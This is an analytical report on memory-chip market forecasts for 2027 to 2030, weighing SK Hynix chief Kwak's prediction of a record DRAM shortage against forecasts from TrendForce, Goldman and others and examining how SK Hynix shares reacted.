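HBM is an exception to the slowdown. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that HBM prices will rise 70 to 140% in 2027, which would match part of the increase that buyers of conventional DRAM have already paid. Goldman expects the HBM market to grow from $60 billion in 2026 to $200 billion in 2027, mostly because of higher prices.

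TrendForce has badly underestimated the memory boom before. In January 2026 it forecast a price rise of just over 60% for the first quarter, but server DRAM prices rose 93 to 98%. It also expected the memory market to be worth $552 billion in 2026, but by May had raised this to $889 billion. It now expects a slowdown, but it could be wrong again.

### Why DRAM could be tighter in 2027

TrendForce based its July forecast largely on construction dates. Several makers plan to open new DRAM capacity in 2027, but TrendForce expects little of it to reach significant production before the second half of that year, and doesn't expect it to contribute substantially until 2028. SK Hynix's schedule for Yongin fits this timeline well.

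TrendForce expected server shipments to grow faster in 2027 than the 17% it forecast for 2026, with more memory in each server. The supply of server memory modules will grow by only 15 to 20%, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases; Server DRAM Contract Prices Expected to Rise* (2026). To adapt, buyers have begun using 32 or 64 gigabyte modules in some servers that would have had 96 or 128 gigabyte ones.

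Memory makers have low inventories. Goldman estimated in an August report that Samsung and SK Hynix held two to four weeks' worth of chips at the end of June, when four to five weeks is normal. It also expected a larger HBM shortage in 2027 than in 2026, partly because the newest generation has lower yields.

The most useful number for testing Kwak's forecast is Goldman's November estimate of a 5.1% DRAM shortage in 2027, reported by 김 (2026) in *"반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들*. Goldman may calculate the gap differently from TrendForce, but if the two are comparable, the shortage would be about three times as large as in 2026, even after a year in which prices nearly quadrupled. It would still be far smaller than the 20% Chey spoke of in March.

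Goldman has less reason to exaggerate than a memory maker. In the same report, it cut its share-price targets for Samsung and SK Hynix because it had become more cautious about 2028, but left its 2027 price forecast for conventional DRAM unchanged.

Gartner also expected in August that memory would stay tight in 2027 despite the new capacity. Micron's management went further in November, saying 2027 would be tighter than 2026. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said the company had already sold 75% of its 2027 capacity. Micron benefits when customers believe this, but the sales are stronger evidence than an opinion about the market.

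### Which buyers will go without?

Memory makers do not publish the orders they turn down, so nobody can say with confidence in which year they turned away the most buyers. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) gives the clearest warning. It reports that industry sources expected the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters from October 2026.

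A cut of 30 to 50% makes more sense as a forecast of what the big makers will sell to smaller customers than as a forecast of total production, because TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by 27% in 2027. Such a cut would continue the squeeze on module makers that Han described in September. TrendForce describes a similar squeeze in chips for televisions and set-top boxes, where the leading makers have cut production and are leaving the market.

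Server DRAM and HBM take 51% of DRAM bits in 2026. If their use grows by TrendForce's 27% in 2027, the extra memory would equal about 14% of all DRAM output in 2026. Unless total supply grows by more than 14%, makers of phones, PCs, cars and other devices will have less memory to share than in 2026.

Buyers may also order less memory. By July, TrendForce thought that consumer-electronics companies were reaching the limit of what they could pay. If a company drops a cheap phone model because memory costs too much, the shortage has hurt it, but no supplier has refused it an order. A count of refused orders will therefore understate the harm if high prices drive buyers away.

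For small buyers without long-term agreements, 2027 could be the worst year even if the overall gap turns out to be modest.

### What TrendForce changed in November

On 25 November, TrendForce cut its forecasts of 2027 memory revenue. It now expects DRAM revenue to grow 69% to about $1.15 trillion and NAND flash revenue to grow 29% to $419 billion (권, 2026, *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*). It still expects DRAM to be in short supply throughout the year.

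The new figures are lower than TrendForce's previous forecast but higher than its May forecast, so TrendForce must have raised its estimates over the summer or autumn before lowering them. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) gives the more exact DRAM figure in the table.

| Forecast of 2027 revenue, in billions of dollars | DRAM | NAND flash | All memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, January 2026 | – | – | 843 |
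| TrendForce, May 2026 | 903 | 379 | 1,283 |
| Gartner, August 2026 | – | – | 1,076 |
| TrendForce, 25 November 2026 | 1,153 | 419 | 1,572 |

TrendForce's reduced DRAM forecast is still 28% above its May forecast, so the cut is not evidence that the shortage is ending. The increase since May is also not evidence that the shortage will be larger than TrendForce expected then, because much of it comes from price rises that had already happened by November.

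TrendForce lowered its forecasts partly because of Chinese cloud providers. Early in the fourth quarter of 2026, some began cutting the server DRAM orders they had planned for 2027 outside their long-term agreements. North American providers quickly took that memory instead. From the middle of the quarter, Chinese providers also cut their planned purchases of solid-state drives, and the extra North American orders were too small to make up for those cuts.

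According to *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026), the Chinese companies were short of AI processors, already held large stocks of memory and were earning less from AI than they had hoped. Memory is useless in a server without a processor. New American rules add to the processor shortage by limiting advanced AI chips for data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Export controls can therefore reduce demand for memory even where they don't restrict memory itself.

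North American buyers quickly took the DRAM even at record prices, which is good evidence that it was scarce. Some may have been stockpiling, but they did not stockpile enough solid-state drives to absorb the Chinese cuts.

The cancelled orders may still have reduced the DRAM shortage. In the invented example, buyers want 125 units and makers supply 118.2. If Chinese companies cancel an order for one unit and it goes to an American company that was already trying to buy one, makers still sell 118.2 units, but total demand falls to 124 and the gap narrows from 5.4% to 4.7%. The gap would stay the same only if the American company had not wanted that unit before.

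Two days later, TrendForce published a more cautious outlook. Buyers were reviewing their plans because the result of the US midterm elections might affect data-center construction and Nvidia might change how it finances neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI). すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) sets out the two scenarios. In the base case, conventional DRAM prices flatten in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028. In the pessimistic case, server makers cut purchases and use up their stocks, and prices start to fall in the fourth quarter of 2027.

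Kim Yong-kwan, who runs strategy at Samsung's chip division, played down the neocloud risk at a conference on 18 November, saying that neoclouds made up only about 8% of the market. But if they also account for 8% of DRAM demand, cutting their purchases by about two thirds would remove Goldman's entire 5.1% gap, provided that nobody else bought the chips.

A wider DRAM gap in 2027 is hard to reconcile with prices that stop rising mid-year. The plateau is partly explained by long-term agreements, which cap what many large buyers pay, and by consumer-electronics companies that can't afford further increases. But customers without a cap would normally bid prices up if they were still badly short in the second half. TrendForce's price forecast therefore suggests that the shortage will be most severe early in 2027 and ease as new fabs start producing, even if the year as a whole is the tightest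 in a long time.

### NAND flash is turning the other way

In July, TrendForce expected the NAND flash shortage to last until the second half of 2027, as Circuits Assembly reported. By November, TrendForce expected contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and all types of NAND flash to become cheaper from the second quarter.

TrendForce expects output to rise by 25 to 30% in 2027 as chipmakers open new production lines, stack more layers on each chip and store more bits in each cell, 권 reports. China's YMTC, which shipped 14% of the world's NAND flash in the second quarter of 2026, has become more flexible in price negotiations. Phone and PC makers are likely to put less storage in each device to avoid raising prices.

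If revenue grows by 29% in 2027, as TrendForce forecasts, and the number of bits sold grows by 25 to 30%, the average price per bit will be roughly the same as in 2026. Prices climbed throughout 2026, so they would have to fall well below their year-end level for the two averages to match.

Goldman is more optimistic for the makers. In November it lowered its forecast for NAND flash, but it still expects the 2027 price to be 20% higher than in 2026. Much of that increase could come from price rises during 2026, so prices could fall during 2027 and still match the forecast. Even this forecast does not describe the worst NAND flash shortage in history.

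The NAND flash market also slightly weakens the case for a record DRAM shortage in 2027. Goldman forecasts a DRAM shortage of 5.1% that year, about the same as the 4 to 5% NAND shortage that TrendForce estimated for 2026. The NAND shortage could disappear within a year. DRAM is better protected from such a reversal, because HBM uses so many wafers and fabs take so long to build. But new supply and a few large cancellations could still close a 5% gap.

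### DRAM and NAND flash compared

| Meaning of "worst" | DRAM in 2027 | NAND flash in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Widest gap | Probably the widest in fifteen years; no good data on older shortages | No, a surplus is more likely |
| Highest price | Probably higher than in 2026, though prices may fall late in the year | Probably not, as prices should start falling early in the year |
| Fastest price rises | No for conventional DRAM, where 2026 was far worse; possibly for HBM | No |
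| Most buyers refused | Possibly, among buyers without long-term agreements | Unlikely |

The evidence for Kwak's forecast is strongest on the measure closest to what he said, but only for DRAM. The evidence is much weaker if he meant that production would grow unusually slowly. TrendForce expects strong growth in DRAM bits from 2026 through 2028, and NAND flash output will grow by at least a quarter in 2027. DRAM is in short supply because demand is growing even faster.

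A forecast about memory as a whole has to be judged on NAND flash as well as DRAM, because flash will bring in 27% of memory revenue in 2027, on TrendForce's November figures. Adding up the bits of both would be misleading, since the industry makes far more flash than DRAM. A small percentage surplus of flash would outweigh a serious DRAM shortage in the total, even though server makers cannot use the spare flash chips as working memory.

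## Could the shortage last beyond 2030?

By late November 2026, several forecasters outside the memory industry expected DRAM prices to fall in 2028, while SK Hynix still expected the shortage to last through 2030. Kwak gave that forecast on 27 August, at a press briefing after the groundbreaking in Indiana, and Lee quotes him as seeing no "clear signs of a current downturn".

Accounts of the briefing differ on how definite Kwak was. Seong's *AI Is Changing the Memory Cycle* (2026) reports that he gave no precise timeframe. A third Korean report, summarized in Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end* (2026), may explain the difference. In it, Kwak said nobody knew exactly how long the shortage would last, then said the company expected it to last until the end of 2030.

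Kwak's July forecast covered only SK Hynix's own capacity and extended beyond 2030. In August he spoke of the shortage in general and looked only as far as 2030. The August forecast is easier to check because it has an end date and covers more than one company.

### Forecasts for 2028 and after

The table lists Kwak's forecast alongside the others. Yang and Li report the views of UBS and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Most of the November forecasts come from a survey of analysts in 凤凰网's *内存市场将何去何从？* (2026).

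| Forecaster | Date (2026) | Shortage | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron | June | Could not say when supply would catch up | – |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | June | Several more years for AI memory | – |
| UBS | July | DRAM short until at least Q2 2028 | – |
| Kwak, SK Hynix | August | Through 2030 | – |
| Bernstein and Nomura | November | Through Q4 2027, with more supply in 2028–29 | – |
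| Goldman Sachs | November | DRAM 5.1% short in 2027, 1.2% in 2028 | Down about 20% in 2028 |
| BNP Paribas | November | – | Falling from mid-2027 |
| TrendForce, base case | November | Eases in 2028 | Falling from Q1 2028 |
| GF Securities, base case | November | – | Half the 2027 level in 2028 |

The longest forecasts come from companies that sell memory or AI processors. Most of the forecasts from outside analysts are also newer, so those analysts could account for the order cuts by Chinese cloud providers, which began after Kwak spoke in August. But the analysts influence each other. GF Securities, a Chinese broker, lowered its price forecast because TrendForce had found demand weaker than expected, according to 金融界's *广发证券（香港）下调2027年DRAM合约价格涨幅预期，2028年基准情景常规DRAM价格或较2027年跌50%* (2026).

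Karl Ackerman of BNP Paribas expects the earliest fall. He cites new wafer supply, falling shipments of PCs and phones, and less HBM in Nvidia's upcoming Rubin Ultra processor. Designers may be using less HBM because it is scarce, but each processor will need less of it either way.

Goldman forecasts a NAND flash shortage of 2.2% in 2027 and 0.3% in 2028, while TrendForce expects a surplus in 2027. If either forecast is right, the flash shortage is unlikely to last until 2030.

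TrendForce underestimated price rises in late 2025 as well as in early 2026. In late October 2025, it raised its forecast for that quarter's increase in conventional DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23% (*Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025), but DRAM prices rose by 53–58%. TrendForce was this far off with only two months of the quarter left, so its forecast for early 2028 could easily be wrong too.

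### TrendForce's two scenarios

In TrendForce's base-case scenario, published on 27 November, conventional DRAM prices level off in the second half of 2027, and contract prices for every type of DRAM start to fall in the first quarter of 2028, according to すまほん!!.

How long the shortage lasts depends on memory supply and server demand. Bit supply is forecast to grow strongly from 2026 through 2028 as makers open new capacity and move to finer circuits, while growth in server shipments is forecast to slow in 2028. The supply forecast is safer because many of the fabs are already under construction. If server growth doesn't slow, the shortage could last beyond TrendForce's date.

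In the pessimistic case, server makers cut their purchases, neoclouds invest less or merge, and the United States tightens its export rules again. Server growth could then slow as early as 2027, and conventional DRAM prices could start to fall in the fourth quarter of that year and fall faster in 2028.

The start of the decline differs by only one quarter between the two cases. They differ more in how far prices fall, but すまほん!! gives no figures for this.

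TrendForce used scenarios because it could not yet tell how much three recent developments would reduce demand, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). One was the US midterm elections, which might change policies that affect data-center construction. Even if no company cancels a project, construction delays would postpone the need for memory and could move demand out of 2027 and 2028, just as new fabs start producing.

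Another was that Nvidia might change how it finances neoclouds. These companies need a lot of money to buy AI processors, and under stricter terms they could buy fewer. They would then also need less HBM, server DRAM and flash storage.

The third was a set of US Commerce Department export rules. They limit AI chips for data centers that serve Chinese companies, and they require foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, to get permission before shipping restricted chips for Chinese designers. TrendForce says the rules may hold back DRAM demand in Asia.

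GF Securities analyst Jeff Pu (蒲得宇) assumes a 2027 contract price of $16 per gigabyte for conventional DRAM. For 2028 he expects $8 in the base case, $12 if demand is strong and $4 if it weakens sharply. TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?*, written for computer buyers, calls the fall to $4 the "extreme best-case scenario".

Memory would still be expensive at $8. On TrendForce's November price path, conventional DRAM would cost about seven times as much in 2027 as in the third quarter of 2025. Half that price would still be three and a half times the 2025 level, and even Pu's lowest price would be nearly twice that level. A large fall in 2028 therefore wouldn't by itself bring prices back to where they were before the boom.

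### How prices can fall while demand exceeds capacity

Goldman expects DRAM prices to fall by about 20% in 2028, even with demand still a little over 1% above supply. Prices are high at the end of a severe shortage because buyers are desperate. As the gap narrows, fewer buyers lack the memory they need to finish a server, and those with stocks can wait for a lower offer. Memory also gets cheaper to make as more bits fit on each wafer, so makers can cut prices and still earn a good margin.

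The reverse can happen too. In October 2026, Han reported that price increases had slowed sharply while the shortage was getting worse.

Demand can exceed one company's capacity even more easily, because customers who want one product may not be able to use another. Suppose a maker has 100 wafers and can stack only 40 wafers' worth of HBM:

| Wafers' worth of memory | HBM | Conventional DRAM | Total |
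|---|---|---|---|
| Customers want | 50 | 55 | 105 |
| The company can make | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Difference | −10 | +5 | −5 |

Total demand would exceed what the company can make, so Kwak's July forecast would hold for it. But it would still have conventional DRAM left over, and if its rivals did too, the price of conventional DRAM would fall. The company could use the spare wafers for HBM only after expanding its stacking plant.

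The length of the shortage also depends on whether "demand" means what customers request or what they will buy. South Korea's KB Securities expects DRAM demand to grow 25% in 2027 and supply 18%. Starting from the 1.5% shortage of 2026, that would leave the market about 7% short. Yet KB also expects large customers to get only about 70% of what they want. Smaller customers are unlikely to be better supplied, so the 30% gap is probably measured against what large customers request, including inflated orders. SK Hynix could therefore keep receiving more requests than it can fill after the market-wide shortage has nearly ended.

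### Would customized memory make a slump milder?

Kwak expects any future downturn to be mild because joint work on HBM makes demand easier to predict. But HBM is still a small part of the market. Goldman forecasts $200 billion for HBM in 2027, about 17% of the DRAM revenue TrendForce expects that year.

HBM is also made in the same factories as conventional DRAM. In Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*, TrendForce says makers can switch capacity to conventional DRAM if buyers reject their HBM prices. They could do the same if HBM orders fell. Each bit of HBM they stopped making would free enough capacity for about three bits of conventional DRAM.

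If a maker runs 80 wafers of conventional DRAM and 20 of HBM, and its HBM orders fall by a quarter, it can switch five wafers to conventional DRAM and raise that output by 6%. If every maker did this, the extra supply would exceed the shortage Goldman expects in 2027. Weaker AI demand for custom memory can therefore cause a glut of standard memory.

The Asia Business Daily's *Even Including HBM... Overall DRAM Prices May Drop Up to 5%* reports that memory makers were moving some HBM capacity to DDR5 in late 2024. TrendForce expected the extra DDR5, together with weak demand and more DDR4 from Chinese makers, to push prices down in early 2025.

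Customization does not protect HBM's own price either. Nvidia worked closely with the three main suppliers, but the price still depended on how much competition they faced. When talks about memory for 2026 began in May 2025, buyers had more bargaining power. Early prices for HBM3E were significantly lower than the year before, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). By December, a shortage of conventional DRAM and larger orders for AI processors were pushing HBM prices up.

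Kwak's argument is stronger if a slump starts with phones and PCs. EconoTimes reports that TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, which is $24 to $44 per gigabyte. If conventional DRAM fell to $8 per gigabyte, a wafer of HBM4 would earn at least as much as a wafer of conventional DRAM, even at $24. Makers could then limit the fall in conventional prices by moving wafers to HBM, but only as long as AI companies wanted the extra HBM.

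The industry's record also counts against him. DRAM prices fell sharply after the 2017–18 shortage and again in the slump that began in 2022, even though Elpida's bankruptcy in 2012 had left three large makers and good reason to expect less overbuilding and milder gluts. Through joint design, SK Hynix learns how many processors Nvidia plans to sell, but neither company learns how long Nvidia's customers will keep buying at the same rate.

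SK Hynix could still face a slump even if Kwak is right about demand. If the company sold 20% more bits at half the price, its revenue would fall by 40%.

### What rivals could add

Memory makers became much more willing to expand during 2026. In December 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix were telling investment banks they would add capacity cautiously. TrendForce's *Memory Price Rally May Run Past 2028* (2025) reported that their caution was feeding expectations of a boom well past 2028. Within seven months, each had promised 400 trillion won for new fabs in southwest Korea. On 9 July, Micron raised its planned US investment through 2035 from $200 billion to more than $250 billion.

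Most of this spending can't increase memory output before the end of the decade. The fabs that could add output in 2028 are already under construction, and DRAMeXchange expects them to add a substantial amount that year.

On Goldman's figures, 1.2% more DRAM supply than planned would end the shortage in 2028. Samsung could provide that alone by raising its output about 3% above plan, if its share of bits produced is close to its 38% share of revenue. An unexpected improvement in yield might be enough to achieve that increase.

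Memory makers can afford to expand faster. TechInsights expects Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to generate about $1.3 trillion in free cash flow from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, after paying for their investments. The availability of clean rooms and machines limits how fast they can expand, as does their willingness to risk a glut. Each maker profits if its rivals hold back, but loses sales to them if it holds back alone.

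China's CXMT has the strongest reason to expand, since it is still building market share. In December 2025, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) projected that CXMT's output would grow significantly faster than the industry average. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), published in January, says CXMT is rapidly upgrading its production processes and plans to make high-capacity DDR5 and HBM. CXMT is using Chinese equipment, which makes it less dependent on foreign suppliers.

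If CXMT has 9% of world output, as its revenue share suggests, growing by half would add 4 to 5% to world supply. Despite its size, that increase may not close the 2027 gap, because demand is also growing and forecasters have presumably counted much of CXMT's expansion already. CXMT would shorten the shortage only if it grew faster than they expect. Foreign customers would help it grow faster, and Yang and Li mention reports that Apple is considering Chinese suppliers for some of its chips.

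### What if AI spending slows?

A fall in demand could end the shortage faster than new fabs could. HBM and standard server modules take about half of all DRAM bits. If their buyers cut purchases by 10%, total demand would fall by about 5%, roughly the shortage Goldman expects in 2027. In 2028, a cut of less than 3% would be enough.

In July, Bank of America still expected the largest cloud providers to raise capital spending from about $851 billion in 2026 to $1.15 trillion in 2027. The bank saw no sign of financial stress in the $244 billion the providers had raised that year. Ganglani reports that by late October, investors were worried about delays in data-center construction and returns on AI spending. The International Monetary Fund warned about rising debt and about circular financing, in which AI companies fund each other's purchases.

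The Bank of Korea also became more cautious. On 13 July it dismissed investors' fears that the chip cycle had peaked and expected the boom to continue "for some time", according to The Korea Times' *BOK sees AI-driven chip supercycle continuing, dismisses 'peak-out' concerns* (2026). On 27 October it estimated that a slowdown in spending by American technology companies could reduce South Korea's 2027 chip exports by $50 billion to $100 billion compared with its earlier forecast. The estimate assumed a 10% fall in the price of Korean chips, according to *AI“金丝雀”拉响警报* (冯, 2026). The slowdown would also lower South Korea's economic growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

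The October estimate doesn't contradict the bank's July view, because the bank was modelling a possible slowdown and still considered the outlook uncertain. The estimate is also mild for a pessimistic case. South Korea exported $56.4 billion of chips in October 2026, almost half of its total exports, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026). At that rate, chip exports would total about $677 billion a year, and the larger loss would be 15% of that. Goldman expects prices to fall twice as much in 2028 without assuming a collapse in AI spending, and in Pu's base case they fall five times as much.

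A severe AI slump could also hurt sales of phones and PCs. Oxford Economics modelled a technology slump in which falling share prices cut consumer spending and companies pay more to borrow. In that scenario, the US economy is 2% smaller in 2028 than it would otherwise have been, and the euro area's is 1.4% smaller. Phone and PC makers would then be less able to buy the memory that data center operators no longer wanted.

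In a milder slowdown, they would probably buy much of it. Phone and PC makers, like cloud providers, have been buying less memory than they wanted, and some would order more if prices fell. This unmet demand is a better reason than custom design to expect a limited slump, because it includes standard memory as well as HBM.

### Why a forecast for 2030 is so uncertain

Kwak gave no supply and demand figures for 2030, and the figures others have published don't compare the number of bits makers will produce with the number customers will want. Omdia expects demand to grow 19% a year from 2025 to 2030. SK Hynix's expansion plan uses a forecast of investment in AI data centers. BNP Paribas estimates memory's share of large technology companies' spending.

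Small errors in the assumed growth rate of demand become large over five years. If demand grows 19% a year, it will be 2.39 times its 2025 level in 2030. At 16% it will be 2.10 times that level, and at 22% it will be 2.70 times, so an error of three percentage points a year changes the result by 12 or 13%. That is more than twice the shortage Goldman expects in 2027. Even if a calculation showed a 5% shortage for 2030, a surplus would also be quite possible.

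Under the BNP estimate, spending on memory in 2030 depends heavily on how fast AI spending grows. Ackerman expects memory to take 40% of large technology companies' spending in 2027 and 27% in 2030. The 2027 share is far below the 68% of cloud providers' capital spending that TrendForce forecast in August. If the companies' total spending stayed flat after 2027, they would spend about a third less on memory in 2030 than in 2027. If it grew about 49% a year, as SK Hynix expects investment in AI data centers to do, they would spend more than twice as much.

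Supply in 2030 isn't fixed yet. SK Hynix has to commit to equipment almost two years before a new clean room produces wafers, so memory makers will probably decide in 2028 on much of their new capacity for 2030.

In TrendForce's base case, prices will be falling then. If makers respond by delaying new equipment, they will have less capacity in 2030, and a recovery in demand could cause another shortage. SK Hynix spent only 8.3 trillion won on new capacity and equipment during the 2023 slump, and by late 2025 memory was scarce again. So Kwak could be right that memory will be short in 2030, even if the present shortage ends in 2028.

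## How did the press and investors react?

SK Hynix's shares lost more than half their value between late June and early December 2026, while its quarterly profit rose to a record. Kwak gave his forecast partway through the decline, but investors kept selling. Journalists doubted the forecast to varying degrees.

### How outlets presented the forecast

Yang and Li presented Kwak's remarks alongside speculation that AI investment was nearing a turning point, then quoted executives and analysts who still expected memory to be scarce. Several other outlets reported his remarks from their interview, each with its own emphasis.

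Hardware sites write for computer buyers, who benefit from a memory glut. TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026) warned that new factories would take years to open and that the AI bubble might have burst by then, leaving makers with too much capacity. That would hurt memory makers and their investors but be "a welcome change" for people facing soaring electronics prices. The article noted that Micron was cutting 15% of its staff in early 2023, when its shares cost $55. The shares cost $930 when Kwak's forecast came out.

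Outlook Respawn's *SK Hynix Expects AI Memory Shortage Beyond 2030* (2026) appeared on a gaming site but covered investors' worries and did not mention console prices. It cited Morningstar analysts Jing Jie Yu, who thought new capacity in 2027 and 2028 could push memory prices down, and Lorraine Tan, who warned that AI companies' future income was uncertain and that they were relying more on outside funding. The article also presented Kwak's remark about his own company's capacity as a forecast of an industry-wide shortage "well beyond 2030".

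Where SK Hynix builds its fabs also matters in South Korea. 권, writing for the news site iNews24, gave equal space in the headline to the record shortage and possible fabs in the United States, Japan and Southeast Asia. The article listed Kwak's conditions for a site and the company's domestic spending plans. It repeated forecasts of a long shortage from Nvidia's Jensen Huang and UBS, but left out the doubts about AI spending that Reuters had reported.

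Chinese coverage ranged from careful to reckless. 杨's article on the financial site Wallstreetcn, *SK海力士CEO：2027年将迎来史上最严重存储芯片短缺，供不应求或持续至2030年后*, kept Kwak's distinction between the industry's shortage in 2027 and his company's capacity after 2030. 杨 told investors that several years of shortage would make memory makers' earnings easier to predict. 杨 also described SK Hynix's long-term contracts as a hedge against a future glut, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage that has no predicted end.

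Sina's *SK海力士CEO一锤定音：存储周期已死，AI永久缺货！* (2026) said in its headline that the memory cycle was dead and that AI would be short of memory forever, a slogan of the article's own. The article includes a long interview transcript, labelled as the Reuters original, that is not a reliable record of what Kwak said. In it, he supposedly forecasts that world demand for DRAM and NAND flash will exceed all makers' combined capacity after 2030, but the Reuters story contains no such statement. The transcript also has him spending the listing money on new fabs in Cheongju and Icheon, although the company had assigned much of it to Yongin.

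### Why the forecast did not cause the first-day rise

The shares had fallen 18% over the two weeks before the listing. On 10 July the new ADRs opened on Nasdaq at $170, 14% above the offer price, and closed at $168, 12.8% above it, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix sinks after Nasdaq debut amid profit-taking, easing earnings optimism* (2026). The Reuters interview already included an afternoon price of $168.85, so the whole rise came before readers could see the forecast. The price then slipped slightly by the close.

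A better explanation is American demand for a stock that had been hard to buy. Buyers in the offering paid nearly 5% more than the Korean price, and by the end of the first day the ADRs cost about 16% more than the same stake in Seoul. That premium was close to the one for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, whose ADRs trade 13 to 14% above its shares at home, as Daniel Yoo of Yuanta Securities pointed out (Sunil, 2026, *SK Hynix shares plunge following strong US market debut*).

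When shares trade at a higher price in New York than in Seoul, traders would normally close the gap by buying in Seoul and selling in New York. James Ooi of Tiger Brokers says in The Standard's *SK Hynix plunges after Nasdaq debut amid profit taking diminishing earnings optimism* that Korean shares are difficult to convert into ADRs, so the gap can persist.

### What analysts blamed for the July fall

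On Monday 13 July, SK Hynix shares fell 15.4% in Seoul to 1,845,000 won. It was their biggest one-day fall in nearly two decades, according to Yang, Hunter and Chauhan in *SK Hynix plunges after Nasdaq debut as memory chip euphoria cools*. According to LSEG data cited by Sunil, it was their biggest ever.

Many analysts blamed the drop on investors who had bought the stock in anticipation of the listing and sold once it was complete, a pattern known as "sell the news". Shortly before the listing, UBS had also advised clients to buy the ADRs and bet against the Seoul shares (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI tumbles below 7,000 in 'Black Monday' sell-off*). Some investors may simply have switched to the American shares (Chen, 2026, *SK hynix shares plunge after blockbuster Nasdaq ADR debut*).

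These explanations cannot account for the whole fall. Samsung had no new listing and still lost 10.7% that day. Investors switching to the ADRs should also have pushed their price up, but they dropped 7.9% in early trading in New York. By then, investors were selling memory stocks in general.

Borrowed money made the selling worse. When shares bought on credit fall far enough, the broker sells them to recover the loan. These forced sales rose from 29 billion won on 8 July to 142 billion on 9 July, and further sales usually follow later. Park (2026), in *SK hynix Plummets*, summarizes a Mirae Asset report that attributed the drop to forced sales and the end of the listing, not to a weaker chip market. But 142 billion won is small for this market. Even on 3 December, a day of light trading, investors traded 17.9 trillion won of shares in the KOSPI, South Korea's main stock index.

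Korea Investment & Securities warned that morning that SK Hynix's second-quarter earnings might disappoint. Ryu Young-ho of NH Investment & Securities said the expected increase in HBM4 shipments did not seem to have happened on a large scale. He added that SK Hynix would gain less than Samsung from rising conventional DRAM prices because it made more HBM.

Analysts' estimates for the quarter support Ryu's second point. Ansari and Garg (2026), writing for S&P Global, report that analysts expected $35 billion of revenue from conventional DRAM, up 448% from a year earlier, and $6.1 billion from HBM, up 32%. HBM would bring in about 15% of DRAM revenue. If HBM sold at the same price per bit as conventional DRAM but needed three times as much wafer capacity per bit, it would occupy about a third of the company's DRAM wafers. SK Hynix's lead in HBM had made the stock a favorite but was now holding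 back the company's earnings.

The warnings about earnings proved correct. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 60.5 trillion won in the second quarter, 8% less than the 65.5 trillion estimate Reuters quoted on the day of the listing. That was still more than the company earned in all of 2025.

These reactions reflected a disagreement about how long the boom would last. Yoo said investors were "really confused about what's going to happen to the memory demand". Phillip Wool of Rayliant Global Advisors disagreed that the outlook had worsened. He thought investors held too many Korean and Taiwanese chip shares after their long rise and were prudently selling some.

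Kim Seok-hwan of Mirae Asset also saw little sign of a downturn. South Korea's chip exports in the first ten days of July were 193% higher than a year earlier, though he acknowledged that higher prices explained some of the increase. Current export figures can't establish what customers will buy in 2028.

None of the analysts quoted by Lee, AsiaOne or Sunil mentioned Kwak's forecast. The forecast had been public for a whole weekend when the shares fell.

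### From the peak to December

The table gives closing prices in Seoul. The 22 June price comes from *SK hynix overtakes Samsung in market value amid AI-driven chip boom* (Jun, 2026). The 10 July price is calculated from the following Monday's percentage fall.

| Date (2026) | Price in won | Change since 22 June | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 2,919,000 | – | SK Hynix overtook Samsung in market value |
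| 10 July | 2,180,000 | −25% | ADRs began trading in New York |
| 13 July | 1,845,000 | −37% | Chip shares plunged |
| 23 October | 1,277,000 | −56% | SK Hynix had dropped the Solidigm listing |
| 28 October | 1,487,000 | −49% | Record results and a larger payout |
| 3 December | 1,340,000 | −54% | Sixth day of a market rally |
| 4 December | 1,250,000 | −57% | Report of weak revenue at OpenAI |

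The shares peaked slightly above the June close in the table. They passed 3 million won for the first time in premarket trading on 23 June, according to Edaily's *SK하이닉스, 프리마켓서 사상 첫 300만원 돌파[특징주]* (2026). This is why Ganglani could describe the shares on 28 October as just over 50% below their mid-year peak, even after they jumped 10.9% that day.

Part of the fall reflects a stronger won. A dollar bought 1,537 won on 22 June and 1,323 on 4 December, so the shares fell by 57% in won but about 50% in dollars. Samsung's shares lost 47% in won over the same period, so most of SK Hynix's fall was common to both Korean memory makers.

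### The Solidigm listing and the payout

In late October, SK Hynix stopped considering a US listing for Solidigm, its American subsidiary, which makes NAND flash storage. SK Hynix's shares rose 4.4% the next day, even though an index of American chip stocks had fallen 6.7% overnight, according to Lee (2026), in *SK hynix bucks AI sell-off after scrapping Solidigm IPO review*.

A separate listing can lower the value of the parent's shares. Once outsiders own part of the subsidiary, the parent's shareholders have a smaller claim on its profits. Investors who want only the flash business can also buy the subsidiary directly. Yang Hyun-kyung of iM Securities thought the decision would ease worries about dilution and a lower valuation.

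On the October earnings call, Kwak instead blamed market volatility and the slide in chip stocks. Ganglani describes the listing as postponed, while Lee reports that the company had dropped its review. If poor market conditions were the only obstacle, SK Hynix could revive the plan when chip stocks recover, and the worry about dilution would return.

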